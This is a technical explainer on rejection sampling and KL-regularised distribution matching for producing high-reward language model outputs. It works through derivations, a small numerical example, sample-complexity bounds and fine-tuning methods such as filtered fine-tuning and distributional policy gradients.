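# Rejection sampling and learned distribution matching for producing high-reward language model outputs

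## The distribution both methods aim at

Rejection sampling and distribution matching are two ways to get better outputs from a language model when those outputs can be scored for quality. Rejection sampling leaves the model unchanged. The developer draws many responses to the same prompt and discards most of the poor ones. Distribution matching changes the model's parameters so that a single draw follows, as nearly as possible, the distribution that this discarding would have produced. Training takes a lot of computation once and gives an approximation, but it avoids the extra computation that rejection sampling needs at every use.

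Comparing the two methods makes sense because both can aim at the same probability distribution over responses. The original model, the score, and a number that sets how much the score counts together determine this distribution.

### Responses, rewards and divergence

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a distribution π(y|x) over complete responses y to a prompt x. The reference model, π_ref, is the model before it is optimised for reward.

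The reward model r(x,y) gives each response a number. It is usually a network trained on human comparisons of paired responses to predict which one people prefer. For mathematics or code, it can instead be a verifier, a program that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

The last ingredient is a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is

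KL(p, q) = Σ_y p(y) log [ p(y) / q(y) ]

The KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when p and q are identical, positive otherwise, and infinite if p gives any probability to a response that q rules out. Swapping p and q can change its value.

A small example can be worked out by hand. Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A, B, C and D. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the reward model gives them rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Better responses are rarer, which is when either method is worth using. The mean reward under the reference model is 0.75.

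### Why reward alone is a bad objective

In the example, the model with the highest mean reward always returns D, for a mean of 3, because any probability left on A, B or C lowers the average. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They distinguish it from two better-known problems in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), poor exploration and faulty reward models. A learner that had tried every possible response would still settle on D. Even if r captured human preferences perfectly and D were the best response, a model that could produce only D would have lost most of what makes a generative model useful. The paper cites reports from 2017 to 2021 of falling fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code generation.

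*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the expected-reward objective itself. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, examines the case where a verifier gives every correct answer a reward of exactly 1. Every distribution over correct answers then has the same mean reward, so the objective does not favour a model that produces the full variety of correct proofs over one that always repeats the same proof. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, note that some recipes for training reasoning models nevertheless optimise this objective alone.

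### Deriving the target

The standard repair is to charge the model for moving away from the reference model. The objective becomes

J(π) = E_{y~π}[ r(x,y) ] − β KL(π, π_ref)

where E denotes the mean over responses drawn from π. The temperature β is a price, in units of reward per nat of divergence. The optimum has a closed form, and the derivation takes three steps.

First, put both terms under one sum:

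J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log [ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) ) ]

Second, notice that the denominator inside the logarithm is almost a probability distribution. It is positive everywhere, but it does not sum to one. Let Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) be its sum, and divide:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Third, substitute this back:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second subtracts a quantity that is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique maximiser, and the best attainable value is β log Z(x). The argument requires Z(x) to be finite, which it is whenever the reward has an upper bound. Dymetman (2026) emphasises in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that the argument uses only the non-negativity of KL and no calculus. The same reasoning covers many prompts at once because the objective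 splits into a separate problem for each prompt, as *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) explains.

In the example at β = 1, the four weights π_ref exp(r) are 0.5, 0.815, 1.108 and 1.004, and their sum Z is about 3.43. Dividing by Z gives target probabilities of about 0.146, 0.238, 0.323 and 0.293. Mean reward rises from 0.75 under the reference model to 1.76 under the target, with a KL of about 0.53 nats from the reference model. The target's objective is 1.76 − 0.53 = 1.23, which equals log Z. The reference model scores 0.75. A model that always returns D scores 3 − 3.00, or almost 0, so it does worse than the reference model.

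*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula using Lagrange multipliers. The derivation also shows that at π*, the quantity r(y) − β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] is the same for every response (1.23 in the example), so moving probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) traces these reweighted distributions to information theory of the 1960s and 1970s. Dymetman lists later work in control theory and reinforcement learning that derived the same formula before people who fine-tune language models rediscovered it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a popular method for training on human preferences, starts from this formula. Notation varies between papers. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, β multiplies the reward, so a large β there corresponds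 to a small β here.

### What the temperature does

| β | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.304 | 0.251 | 0.138 | 1.22 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 1.76 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.264 | 0.649 | 2.55 | 1.65 |
| towards 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

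For each β, the target has the highest mean reward of any distribution with the same KL divergence from the reference model. As β decreases, each additional nat of divergence adds less reward. Going from the reference model to β = 1 raises mean reward by about one point and adds half a nat, while going from β = 0.5 to the limit β → 0 raises it by less than half a point and adds 1.34 nats.

Z cancels when one compares two responses:

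π*(y|x) / π*(y′|x) = [ π_ref(y|x) / π_ref(y′|x) ] × exp( (r(x,y) − r(x,y′)) / β )

D scores one point more than C, which at β = 1 multiplies its odds relative to C by 2.72. But D started out a third as likely as C, so it remains slightly less likely. It becomes the most probable response only when β drops below about 0.91.

This ratio also shows why a KL penalty doesn't guarantee variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the target itself can be concentrated, and that it is under common settings. With a small β, modest differences in reward become large differences in probability. When two correct answers have equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1, so if one started out a thousand times rarer than the other, it stays a thousand times rarer. A training run can then match its target perfectly and still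 produce very little variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* makes the related criticism that the penalty only pushes against the collapse and needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability, which changes the target instead of the penalty.

### The target as a posterior

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π* is the posterior, with Z as the normalising constant. To make this reading literal, they introduce a binary variable O for whether a response is optimal, and set the probability that response y is optimal to exp(r(x,y)/β). Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the rewards cannot be positive.

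Subtracting 3 from every reward in the example multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which Z absorbs, so the target does not change. At β = 1 the weights become 0.05, 0.14, 0.37 and 1, which can be read as the probabilities of a yes. Their average over the reference model is 0.17, which is also an acceptance rate in rejection sampling. Bayes' rule then gives D a posterior probability of 0.05 × 1 / 0.17, or 0.293, as before. The target is therefore the probability of each response given that a draw from the reference model was a good one. On this reading, β sets the strength of the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise describes a strong penalty as corresponding to a modest update of the pretrained model.

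The algebra behind the Bayesian view is exact, but the likelihood is stipulated. There is no empirical reason why, at β = 1, a response that scores one point lower should be e times less likely to be "optimal", and doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β. Korbak and colleagues say that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on settings such as β. They also say it doesn't explain why mean reward during training grows roughly in line with the square root of the KL from the starting model, as Bai and colleagues reported in 2022. The target formula partly explains this pattern. When the reweighting is gentle, the gain in reward is approximately the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model times √(2 KL). At β = 2 this predicts a gain of 0.44 in the example, and the true gain is 0.47. This approximation doesn't explain why the pattern should persist far from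 the reference model or in models partway through training.

Their more ambitious claim is that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for fine-tuning altogether. They argue that reward maximisation degenerates without a divergence term, while methods that minimise a divergence without being reinforcement learning work well, so the divergence must account for the success. One can still write the penalised objective as a mean reward by including the penalty in r. But as Korbak (2024) points out in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, the reward then depends on the parameters of the model being trained and changes with every update. His thesis adopts the milder view that reinforcement learning from human feedback is a special case of distribution matching. That seems right, and it is enough for a comparison with rejection sampling.

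### Choosing a target and drawing from it

The Bayesian reading does let Korbak and colleagues cleanly split the alignment of a language model into two problems: deciding which distribution one wants and getting samples from it. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) had already built their method around the same split in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*.

The second problem exists because the formula for π* does not provide a way to sample from it. The ratio of two given responses' probabilities under π* is easy to compute, but the probabilities themselves require Z, a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of length 100. Even knowing Z would not help generate a response token by token, because the reward is computed only once the response is complete, and the reference model's next-token probabilities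 do not account for it.

Bayesian statistics has two broad families of answers to this difficulty, and Korbak and colleagues match each to a practice with language models. Sampling methods leave the reference model alone and process its draws until what remains follows the posterior; discarding unacceptable responses and drawing again is the simplest of them. Variational methods search among the distributions that a model can represent for one close to the posterior. The identity J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*) shows that training with a KL penalty belongs here, since raising J and reducing the divergence from π* are the same thing. (Other training methods reverse the arguments of that divergence, with different results.)

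The split also distinguishes choosing a bad target, for instance by using an inaccurate reward model, from approximating a good one badly. More samples or longer training help only with the second problem.

### A test instead of a score

When the requirement is yes or no, the target can be the reference model conditioned on passing, rather than one defined by exponentiating a reward. Khalifa and colleagues define this target as π_ref(y|x) b(y) / Z, where b(y) is 1 if the response meets the requirement and 0 if it does not. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Text with a curse word gets probability zero, and all other text keeps its relative probability. This hard target is the closest distribution to the reference model in KL among those that always pass. Z is the reference model's pass rate, and the target's KL from the reference model is −log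 Z.

Suppose that in the example C and D pass and A and B fail. The pass rate is 0.2, the hard target gives C probability 0.75 and D probability 0.25, and the KL is 1.61 nats. Mean reward on the original scale is 2.25. The exponential target at β = 0.5 has almost the same KL, 1.65 nats, but a mean reward of 2.55, because it uses the reward difference between C and D, which the test ignores. This is an advantage only if the difference is meaningful. If D's extra point is an artefact of the reward model, the hard target is the safer choice.

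Kruszewski and colleagues prove that, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the exponential target converges to the hard one as β approaches zero. At any positive β, some failing responses keep some probability. In the example with 0/1 rewards, β = 1 gives a pass rate of only 40 per cent, and a pass rate of 90 per cent needs β of about 0.28. Dymetman's paper on binary rewards shows that the β needed for a given pass rate depends heavily on the reference model. A pass rate of 90 per cent requires β of 0.23 if the reference model passes 10 per cent of the time, 0.45 if it passes 50 per cent of the time, and no reweighting if it already passes 90 per cent of the time. He recommends choosing the pass rate first and calculating β from it, which is sound advice wherever one can first estimate the reference model's own pass rate.

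Khalifa and colleagues also allow requirements on the whole distribution. For example, a developer might require that every text be about sports and that half of the texts mention a female character. No single text can satisfy or violate the second requirement, so a score for individual responses cannot directly express it. The target still has the exponential form, with weights that the developer adjusts until the averages match the requirements.

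### One good answer or a whole distribution

Many users don't need outputs that follow π* exactly. Someone who asks for a summary wants one good summary, so π* matters to them only as a way to reach high reward without drifting too far from sensible text. If the reward model could be trusted, a procedure that always returned D would be enough.

Korbak and colleagues accept this point for tasks such as translation and summarisation, but give two reasons to care about the whole distribution even there. The first is that a model's spread over answers carries information about its uncertainty. The second is that the single most probable output is often poor, and methods that use many samples, such as taking the answer most of them agree on, do better. Theorem proving gives a stronger reason, because one valid proof among hundreds of attempts is enough. Kruszewski and colleagues work with Lean,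 a proof assistant that checks formal proofs automatically. They report both the chance that a single attempt succeeds and the chance that at least one of 256 does, because a hard theorem may need a proof that the reference model rarely produces. A model that has collapsed onto one approach would repeat it across all 256 attempts and could miss that proof.

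## Exact rejection sampling and its price

Rejection sampling uses the probability ratios from the formula for π* to produce samples from π*. It draws from a proposal, a second distribution that is easy to sample (here, the reference model), and keeps each draw with a probability chosen so that the kept draws follow π*. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, credit the method's first formal statement to John von Neumann in 1951.

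### The algorithm and why it works

Let M be the largest value of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all responses to the prompt. The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw a response y from π_ref.
2. Draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. If u is less than π*(y|x) / (M π_ref(y|x)), return y. Otherwise discard y and go back to step 1.

Because M is the largest ratio, the threshold in step 3 is never above 1, so it is a valid probability of acceptance.

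The proof that accepted responses follow π* takes only a few lines. The chance that one round draws y and also accepts it is

π_ref(y|x) × π*(y|x) / (M π_ref(y|x)) = π*(y|x) / M

Summing π*(y|x)/M over all responses y gives 1/M, the probability that a round accepts a response. The probability of y given that the round accepted is therefore (π*(y|x)/M) divided by 1/M, which is π*(y|x). Rounds are independent, so earlier rejections don't change this probability.

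The threshold seems to require Z. But the ratio π*/π_ref equals exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z, and its largest value is M = exp(r_max/β)/Z, where r_max is the highest reward that any response to the prompt can get. Dividing one by the other cancels Z:

probability of accepting y = exp( (r(x,y) − r_max) / β )

The reference model's probabilities also cancel, so a developer needs only samples, their rewards, β and r_max. The method therefore works even with a model that returns only text.

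In the four-response example at β = 1, the acceptance probabilities for A, B, C and D are 0.050, 0.135, 0.368 and 1. Out of 1,000 draws, the reference model produces on average 500 As, 300 Bs, 150 Cs and 50 Ds. The algorithm keeps about 25, 41, 55 and 50, or 171 in all. Dividing each of these counts by the total gives the target probabilities.

### The price of an exact sample

The acceptance rate is 1/M, so a developer draws M responses on average for each one kept. At β = 1 in the example, M is 5.9. Block and Polyanskiy show that the chance of accepting nothing in n draws is at most exp(−n/M), so 27 draws are enough for a 99 per cent chance of at least one acceptance. Each draw requires a full generation and a call to the reward model, but the draws can run in parallel.

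Two ceilings on M follow from M = exp(r_max/β)/Z. Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model, so it is at least exp(r_min/β), where r_min is the lowest reward. That gives

M ≤ exp( (r_max − r_min) / β )

Z is also at least π_ref(best) exp(r_max/β), the best response's term in the sum, so M is at most 1/π_ref(best). If several responses tie for the highest reward, their combined probability replaces π_ref(best).

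| β | M | Acceptance rate | exp((r_max − r_min)/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 36% | 4.5 |
| 1 | 5.9 | 17% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 13.0 | 7.7% | 403 |
| 0.25 | 18.9 | 5.3% | 162,755 |
| towards 0 | 20 | 5% | no limit |

Halving β squares the exponential upper bound on the average number of draws. In the example, the actual average stays far below this bound because D, the best response, already has a probability of one in twenty, so finding it takes no more than 20 draws on average.

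That protection is rare with language models. Suppose D had a probability of one in a billion and every other response scored 0. M would then be almost exactly exp(3/β) down to β = 0.2, where it is about 3.3 million. The second ceiling, a billion, would limit M only at smaller β. A single long text usually has a probability far below one in a billion, so the ceiling helps only when many different responses share the top score, as they can when a verifier marks every correct answer 1.

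The average number of draws per accepted sample also varies by prompt, because r_max does. A developer who uses one global maximum for every prompt still gets exact samples but needs more draws. For example, if β = 1, the global maximum is 3, and the best response to some prompt scores 1, each accepted sample for that prompt takes on average e², or about 7.4, times as many draws as it would with the prompt's own maximum.

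Block and Polyanskiy prove that no rule for choosing among n draws from the reference model, including best-of-N, can multiply any response's probability by more than n. A rule can return y only if y is among the draws, which happens with probability at most n π_ref(y|x). Matching π* exactly from a fixed number of draws therefore takes at least M of them. This minimum depends on how far the target is from the reference model, so using fewer draws requires a different target, a better proposal or some tolerance for error.

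The choice of target strongly affects the number of draws. The hard target is the reference model conditioned on passing a test. Every passing response has the same ratio, 1/Z, where Z is the pass rate, and every failing response has a ratio of zero. The algorithm therefore accepts all passes and rejects all failures, which means drawing until something passes. This takes 1/Z draws on average, which is 5 in the example, where C and D pass, and 10,000 if one response in 10,000 passes. The exponential target at β = 0.5 has nearly the same KL from the reference model but needs 13 draws on average, because the algorithm rejects 86 per cent of the Cs to give D its larger share.

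Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, object to the exponential target partly because of the number of draws it requires. They replace the exponential weight with a linear one, max(0, (r − λ)/β), where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The linear weights solve the same kind of objective with a chi-squared divergence penalty in place of KL. The largest weight, M, is then on the order of the reward range divided by β, so halving β roughly doubles M instead of squaring it. In the example at β = 1, the linear weights give a mean reward of 1.54 and an M of 3.25. An exponential target with the same mean reward needs β of about 1.26 and has an M of about 4.4. The reduction in M is modest here and grows as β shrinks, but the samples follow a different distribution, so the linear weights don't help someone who wants to sample from π* itself.

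### When the highest reward is unknown

When a verifier returns 0 or 1, the maximum reward r_max is 1. A trained reward model usually has no fixed upper limit on its output, and nobody can score every possible response to find the highest reward, so the developer has to guess a value c for r_max.

If the guess for c is too high, sampling stays exact but rejects more responses than necessary, as with the global maximum above. If the guess is too low, exp((r − c)/β) exceeds 1 for some responses. The usual remedy is to cap it at 1, so that the algorithm always accepts those responses. *Quantum Inspired Training for Boltzmann Machines* (2015) applied this remedy to an older kind of neural network. It calls the over-limit configurations "bad" and proves that the output stays close to the target if the constant is large enough.

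With the cap, the acceptance probability is proportional to exp(min(r, c)/β), so the accepted samples exactly follow the target distribution for rewards clipped at c. If the guess c is too low, differences in reward above c have no effect, but the relative odds among all other responses are unchanged.

Suppose a developer in the example draws 20 responses to look for the maximum. The chance that D appears in none of them is 36 per cent. The developer would then probably take C's reward, 2, as the maximum. At β = 1 this corresponds to an M of 2.16 instead of 5.86, and the accepted samples have these proportions:

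| | A | B | C | D | Draws per accepted sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 5.9 |
| With r_max set to 2 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.397 | 0.132 | 2.6 |

The samples take less computation, but D comes up less than half as often as it should. The total variation distance between the sampled and target distributions is 0.16. This is the usual measure of such an error, and it equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of responses.

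Huang and colleagues, adapting a theorem of Block and Polyanskiy, bound this error for any M. Let E be the target probability that the cap cuts off, meaning the sum of π*(y|x) − M π_ref(y|x) over the responses where that difference is positive. If the algorithm gets N draws and falls back on one more, unfiltered draw when it accepts none, then

total variation distance ≤ E + ½ exp( −N(1 − E)/M )

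In the example E is 0.185, and with ten draws the second term adds 0.011. More draws shrink the second term towards zero and do nothing to E, which only a larger M reduces. (Block and Polyanskiy's own proof uses a cruder procedure that discards every response above the limit. In the example it would never return D, and the error would be 0.293.)

Allowing a small E can make sampling practical when exact rejection sampling is impossible. Suppose rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation equal to β. The reward has no maximum, so M is infinite and exact rejection sampling would never accept a response. Setting M to 10 instead gives an E of about 0.01. The responses that make M infinite are so rare, even under the target, that capping their weights hardly changes the result.

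E can also be estimated without Z. The estimate is 1 minus the ratio of the average of exp(min(r, c)/β) to the average of exp(r/β), both taken over the same reference draws. In the example this is 1 − 2.79/3.43, or 0.185. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) bases a method called quasi rejection sampling on this kind of estimate. The user picks a limit without needing to know whether a true bound exists, and gets independent samples and estimates of the acceptance rate and the distance from the target.

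However, if D is missing from the draws, the two averages agree and the estimated error is zero. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give an example in which the proposal draws uniformly from a very large number of outcomes and the target gives about half its probability to one of them. Until the number of draws approaches the number of outcomes, that one will probably not turn up, so all the weights look equal and nothing in the sample indicates a problem. They recommend checking how much of the total weight belongs to the draw with the largest weight, but they use this example to show that their check can fail too. The more common check, an estimate of variance from the same draws, is worse. They prove that it is likely to indicate success by a sample size that doesn't depend on the problem. The bound on E is therefore a guarantee only for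 someone who knows the top of the reward distribution. Otherwise it is an estimate that can fail to account for the high-reward responses the sampling is meant to find.

### Why exp(KL) can be far below M

Averaging over weighted draws, as in the estimate of E, is called importance sampling. It keeps every draw and weights each in proportion to π*/π_ref, so a developer can estimate Z, or the mean reward under π*, without sampling from π*. Chatterjee and Diaconis find that this takes roughly exp(KL(π*, π_ref)) draws.

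The KL divergence is the average of log(π*/π_ref) under the target, while log M is the maximum of the same quantity. An average can't exceed a maximum, so exp(KL) is at most M. It can be much smaller when the maximum occurs on responses that the target almost never produces.

One of their examples has the form of π*. The reference model produces 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the reward is the number of heads. At β = 1.18, the target is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The KL is 8.2 nats, so exp(KL) is about 3,700. But the largest ratio of target to reference probability is 1.4^100, or about 4 × 10^14, for 100 heads in a row. The target would produce that sequence only about three times in 10^16 draws. Exact rejection sampling therefore rejects nearly every sample in order to give the right probability to a sequence that will never appear in practice.

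Capping helps here as well. An M of 20 million, about twenty million times smaller than the exact value, keeps the total variation error below 1 per cent. Huang and colleagues show that, for an error of at most ε, M never needs to exceed the ratio of target to reference probability, averaged over samples from the target, divided by ε. They call this average the coverage coefficient, and a high value means that the reference model covers the target badly. For the coin it is 1.16^100, or 2.8 million, so an M of 280 million guarantees an error of at most 1 per cent, though this is about fourteen times more than necessary.

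The figure of 3,700 needs some care too. The theorem says that with exp(KL + t) draws, the typical error of the estimate is at most a constant times

exp(−t/4) + 2 √P( log ratio > KL + t/2 )

where P is a probability under the target. With exp(KL − t) draws, the estimate of Z will probably be too low, provided that the log ratio rarely falls far below its average. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) notes that the threshold exp(KL), the only part that the original abstract mentions, is less precise than the theorem itself. The margin t matters in practice. Since the log ratio is r/β − log Z, its standard deviation under the target is that of the reward divided by β. For the coin this is 3.9 nats, a factor of about 50 in sample size. A fair coin takes about 25,000 attempts, on average, to produce even one sequence with 70 or more heads, so nobody should expect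 a good estimate from 3,700. The right reading is that exp(KL) gives the scale of the problem when the log ratio stays close to its average, with a margin of a few standard deviations on top. In the four-response example at β = 1, the standard deviation (1.03) is larger than the KL itself (0.53), and the suggested 1.7 draws would be useless.

For the hard target, the log ratio is the same for every response that the target can produce, so its average equals its maximum. This means exp(KL) and M both equal one over the pass rate, and importance sampling has no advantage in scale over rejection sampling.

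Approximate rejection sampling can need far more than exp(KL) draws. Block and Polyanskiy show that if only the KL is known, getting within ε of the target in total variation can take about exp(KL/ε) draws, up to constants in the exponent, and they prove nearly matching upper and lower bounds. To illustrate their lower-bound construction, suppose the target gives 10 per cent of its probability to a kind of response that the reference model produces once in 20,000 draws, and the two otherwise agree. The KL is only 0.67 nats, so exp(KL) is about 2. Yet any rule that picks from 1,000 draws returns this kind of response at most 5 per cent of the time, so the error is at least 0.05. The KL is low because the large log ratio for these responses is weighted by their 10 per cent share of the target.

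These worst cases are a poor guide to typical ones. In the four-response example at β = 1, exp(KL/ε) with ε = 0.1 is about 200, while exact sampling takes an average of 5.9 draws. Block and Polyanskiy get much smaller numbers when they assume a bound on a measure that is more sensitive to large ratios. With the chi-squared divergence, for example, the number of draws grows in proportion to 1/ε. They also compare rejection sampling with importance sampling for estimating many averages at once to within ε. Under a chi-squared bound, both have guarantees of the same order, the divergence divided by ε³, although importance sampling does better for some restricted classes of averages. Weighted draws are a natural choice for estimating averages under the target, but a user who wants a response still has to pick one, and the limit on what any selection rule can do with n draws applies again.

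### Three uses of the name

Papers on language models use "rejection sampling" for three different procedures, and numbers about one of them don't carry over to the others.

In statistics, "rejection sampling" means the algorithm above. It compares each draw with a random threshold, regardless of the other draws. If r_max is correct, an accepted response follows π* exactly. The number of draws needed to get one is random.

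Many papers instead use the name "rejection sampling" for best-of-N, which draws a fixed number of responses and returns the one with the highest reward. It uses no random threshold, and its output does not follow π*. In the example, best-of-N with six draws, close to the average number the exact algorithm needs at β = 1, returns A less than 2 per cent of the time, while A's probability under π* is 14.6 per cent. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) notes that Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant and Meta's Llama 2 paper both use "rejection sampling" for a version that keeps the top k of N responses.

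"Rejection sampling" can also mean filtered fine-tuning, in which a developer samples many responses, keeps those that the reward model scores highest, and trains the model on them with the ordinary supervised loss. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the term this way and describes the method as among the most widely used in preference fine-tuning and among the least documented, with no canonical implementation. If the filter is a pass/fail test and the developer keeps every response that passes, the training data are exact samples from the hard target. Keeping the top few responses to each prompt gives a different distribution, which depends on how many responses the developer sampled.

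Specialists classify the same work differently. The textbook lists Llama 2 and OpenAI's WebGPT as users of the fine-tuning method, while Huang and colleagues cite both papers for best-of-N. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* introduced RSO, which fits more than one category because it takes the accept-or-reject step from statistics and trains on the accepted responses.

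## Training a model to match the target

Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe fine-tuning as a way to pay the cost of sampling during training instead of for every prompt. The quality of the answers then depends on how closely the trained model, π_θ, fits π*. (The θ stands for the model's parameters.)

### What the model has to learn

Dai and Du write out the next-token probabilities that would make complete responses follow π* exactly:

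π*(token | text so far) = π_ref(token | text so far) × ψ(text so far + token) / ψ(text so far)

Here ψ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's possible completions of the text. For the hard target, ψ is the probability that the completed response passes. Suppose the reference model starts half of its proofs by induction and half by contradiction, and 30 per cent of the induction proofs pass but only 10 per cent of the contradiction proofs do. The overall pass rate is 0.2, so the target starts by induction with probability 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 0.75.

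Computing ψ exactly would mean summing over every possible completion at every token. Instead, a network is trained to learn the correction from sampled responses. In practice it learns the correction only approximately, and the distance measure that training minimises determines which errors remain.

### Forward and reverse KL

The forward KL divergence, KL(π*, π_θ), averages log(π*/π_θ) over responses from the target. It is large when the model rarely produces responses that the target produces often. The reverse KL divergence, KL(π_θ, π*), averages log(π_θ/π*) over responses from the model. It is large when the model often produces responses that the target rarely produces.

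Both are zero when the model matches the target, but they can rank imperfect models differently. Take a prompt with two good answers and a bad one, and compare a narrow model with a broad one:

| | Good answer 1 | Good answer 2 | Bad answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow model | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| Broad model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

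Forward KL is lower for the broad model because the narrow one almost never gives the second good answer, while reverse KL is lower for the narrow model because the broad one gives the bad answer 40 per cent of the time. For a user who wants one good answer, the narrow model is better. But if only the second answer turns out to be correct, ten draws from the broad model include it 97 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the narrow model.

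The choice of divergence is more restricted with a hard target, which gives failing responses zero probability. Because a language model gives these responses some probability, the reverse KL is infinite and can't serve as a training objective (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023, *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*). The forward KL remains finite.

### Filtered fine-tuning

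The main training methods all draw responses, weight each one, and move the parameters by that weight times ∇ log π_θ(y|x), the direction that most increases the log-probability of response y. They differ in where the responses come from and how they set the weights.

Filtered fine-tuning has the simplest weights. The forward KL splits into two sums:

KL(π*, π_θ) = Σ_y π*(y|x) log π*(y|x) − Σ_y π*(y|x) log π_θ(y|x)

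Only the second sum depends on the model. Minimising the forward KL therefore means maximising the average log-probability of responses from π*, which is what ordinary supervised fine-tuning does with its training examples. If rejection sampling supplies the examples, every accepted response gets a weight of 1 and every rejected one a weight of 0. The gradient is

∇ KL(π*, π_θ) = −E_{y~π*}[ ∇ log π_θ(y|x) ]

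Two methods from 2023, RAFT and ReST, repeat the cycle of sampling and training. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) draws several responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward, fine-tunes on the kept responses, and draws the next round from the updated model. ReST (reinforced self-training) draws a large batch of responses and fine-tunes several times on those above a reward threshold, raising the threshold each time, before it draws a new batch. Both methods select responses by reward, so their training data don't follow π*.

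Repeating the cycle can also change the target. Suppose each round uses exact rejection sampling at temperature β and the model fits the accepted samples perfectly. Each round then multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), so after k rounds the model follows the target for temperature β/k. Dai and Du derive the same accumulation for reinforcement learning that penalises divergence from the previous version of the model rather than from a fixed reference. In the four-response example, one round at β = 1 gives a mean reward of 1.76, and a second gives the β = 0.5 target, whose mean reward is 2.55. With further rounds, the probability of D approaches 1.

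A pass/fail filter doesn't have this problem. Once a model matches the hard target, filtering its output removes nothing, so a second round has the same target and only reduces the number of samples needed to find passing responses. If the fit is imperfect, however, errors carry over to later rounds. If one round makes a correct answer much rarer, the next round will seldom draw it and has little chance to restore it.

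A developer who draws the same number of responses to every prompt and keeps all that pass will get fifty times as many training examples from a prompt with a 50 per cent pass rate as from one with a 1 per cent pass rate. This imbalance doesn't change the best possible answer distribution for each prompt, but a model that can't fit everything will fit the easy prompts first. Keeping an equal number of passing responses per prompt avoids this but requires many more draws for the hard ones.

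### Weighting samples instead of discarding them

Distributional policy gradients, or DPG, which Parshakova and colleagues introduced in 2019, also minimise the forward KL, but they replace the accept-or-reject step with importance weights. For any proposal q that can produce everything the target can,

∇ KL(π*, π_θ) = −E_{y~q}[ ( π*(y|x) / q(y|x) ) ∇ log π_θ(y|x) ]

The unknown constant Z scales every weight equally, so the learning rate can absorb it. Khalifa and colleagues note that if q were the target itself, every weight would be 1 and the method would be ordinary supervised training.

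With the reference model as a fixed proposal, DPG faces the same difficulty as rejection sampling when good responses are rare. Suppose that one text in 10,000 meets a requirement. A batch of 512 then contains no passing text about 95 per cent of the time, and on the rare occasions when one does appear, it gets a weight of 10,000. Khalifa and colleagues deal with this by improving the proposal during training:

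1. Start with both the model π_θ and the proposal q equal to π_ref.
2. Draw responses from q, weight each by π_ref exp(r/β)/q (or by π_ref b/q for a pass/fail test b), and update π_θ.
3. Use the weighted draws to estimate whether π_θ is now closer to the target than q is, in forward KL. If so, replace q with a copy of π_θ.
4. Return to step 2.

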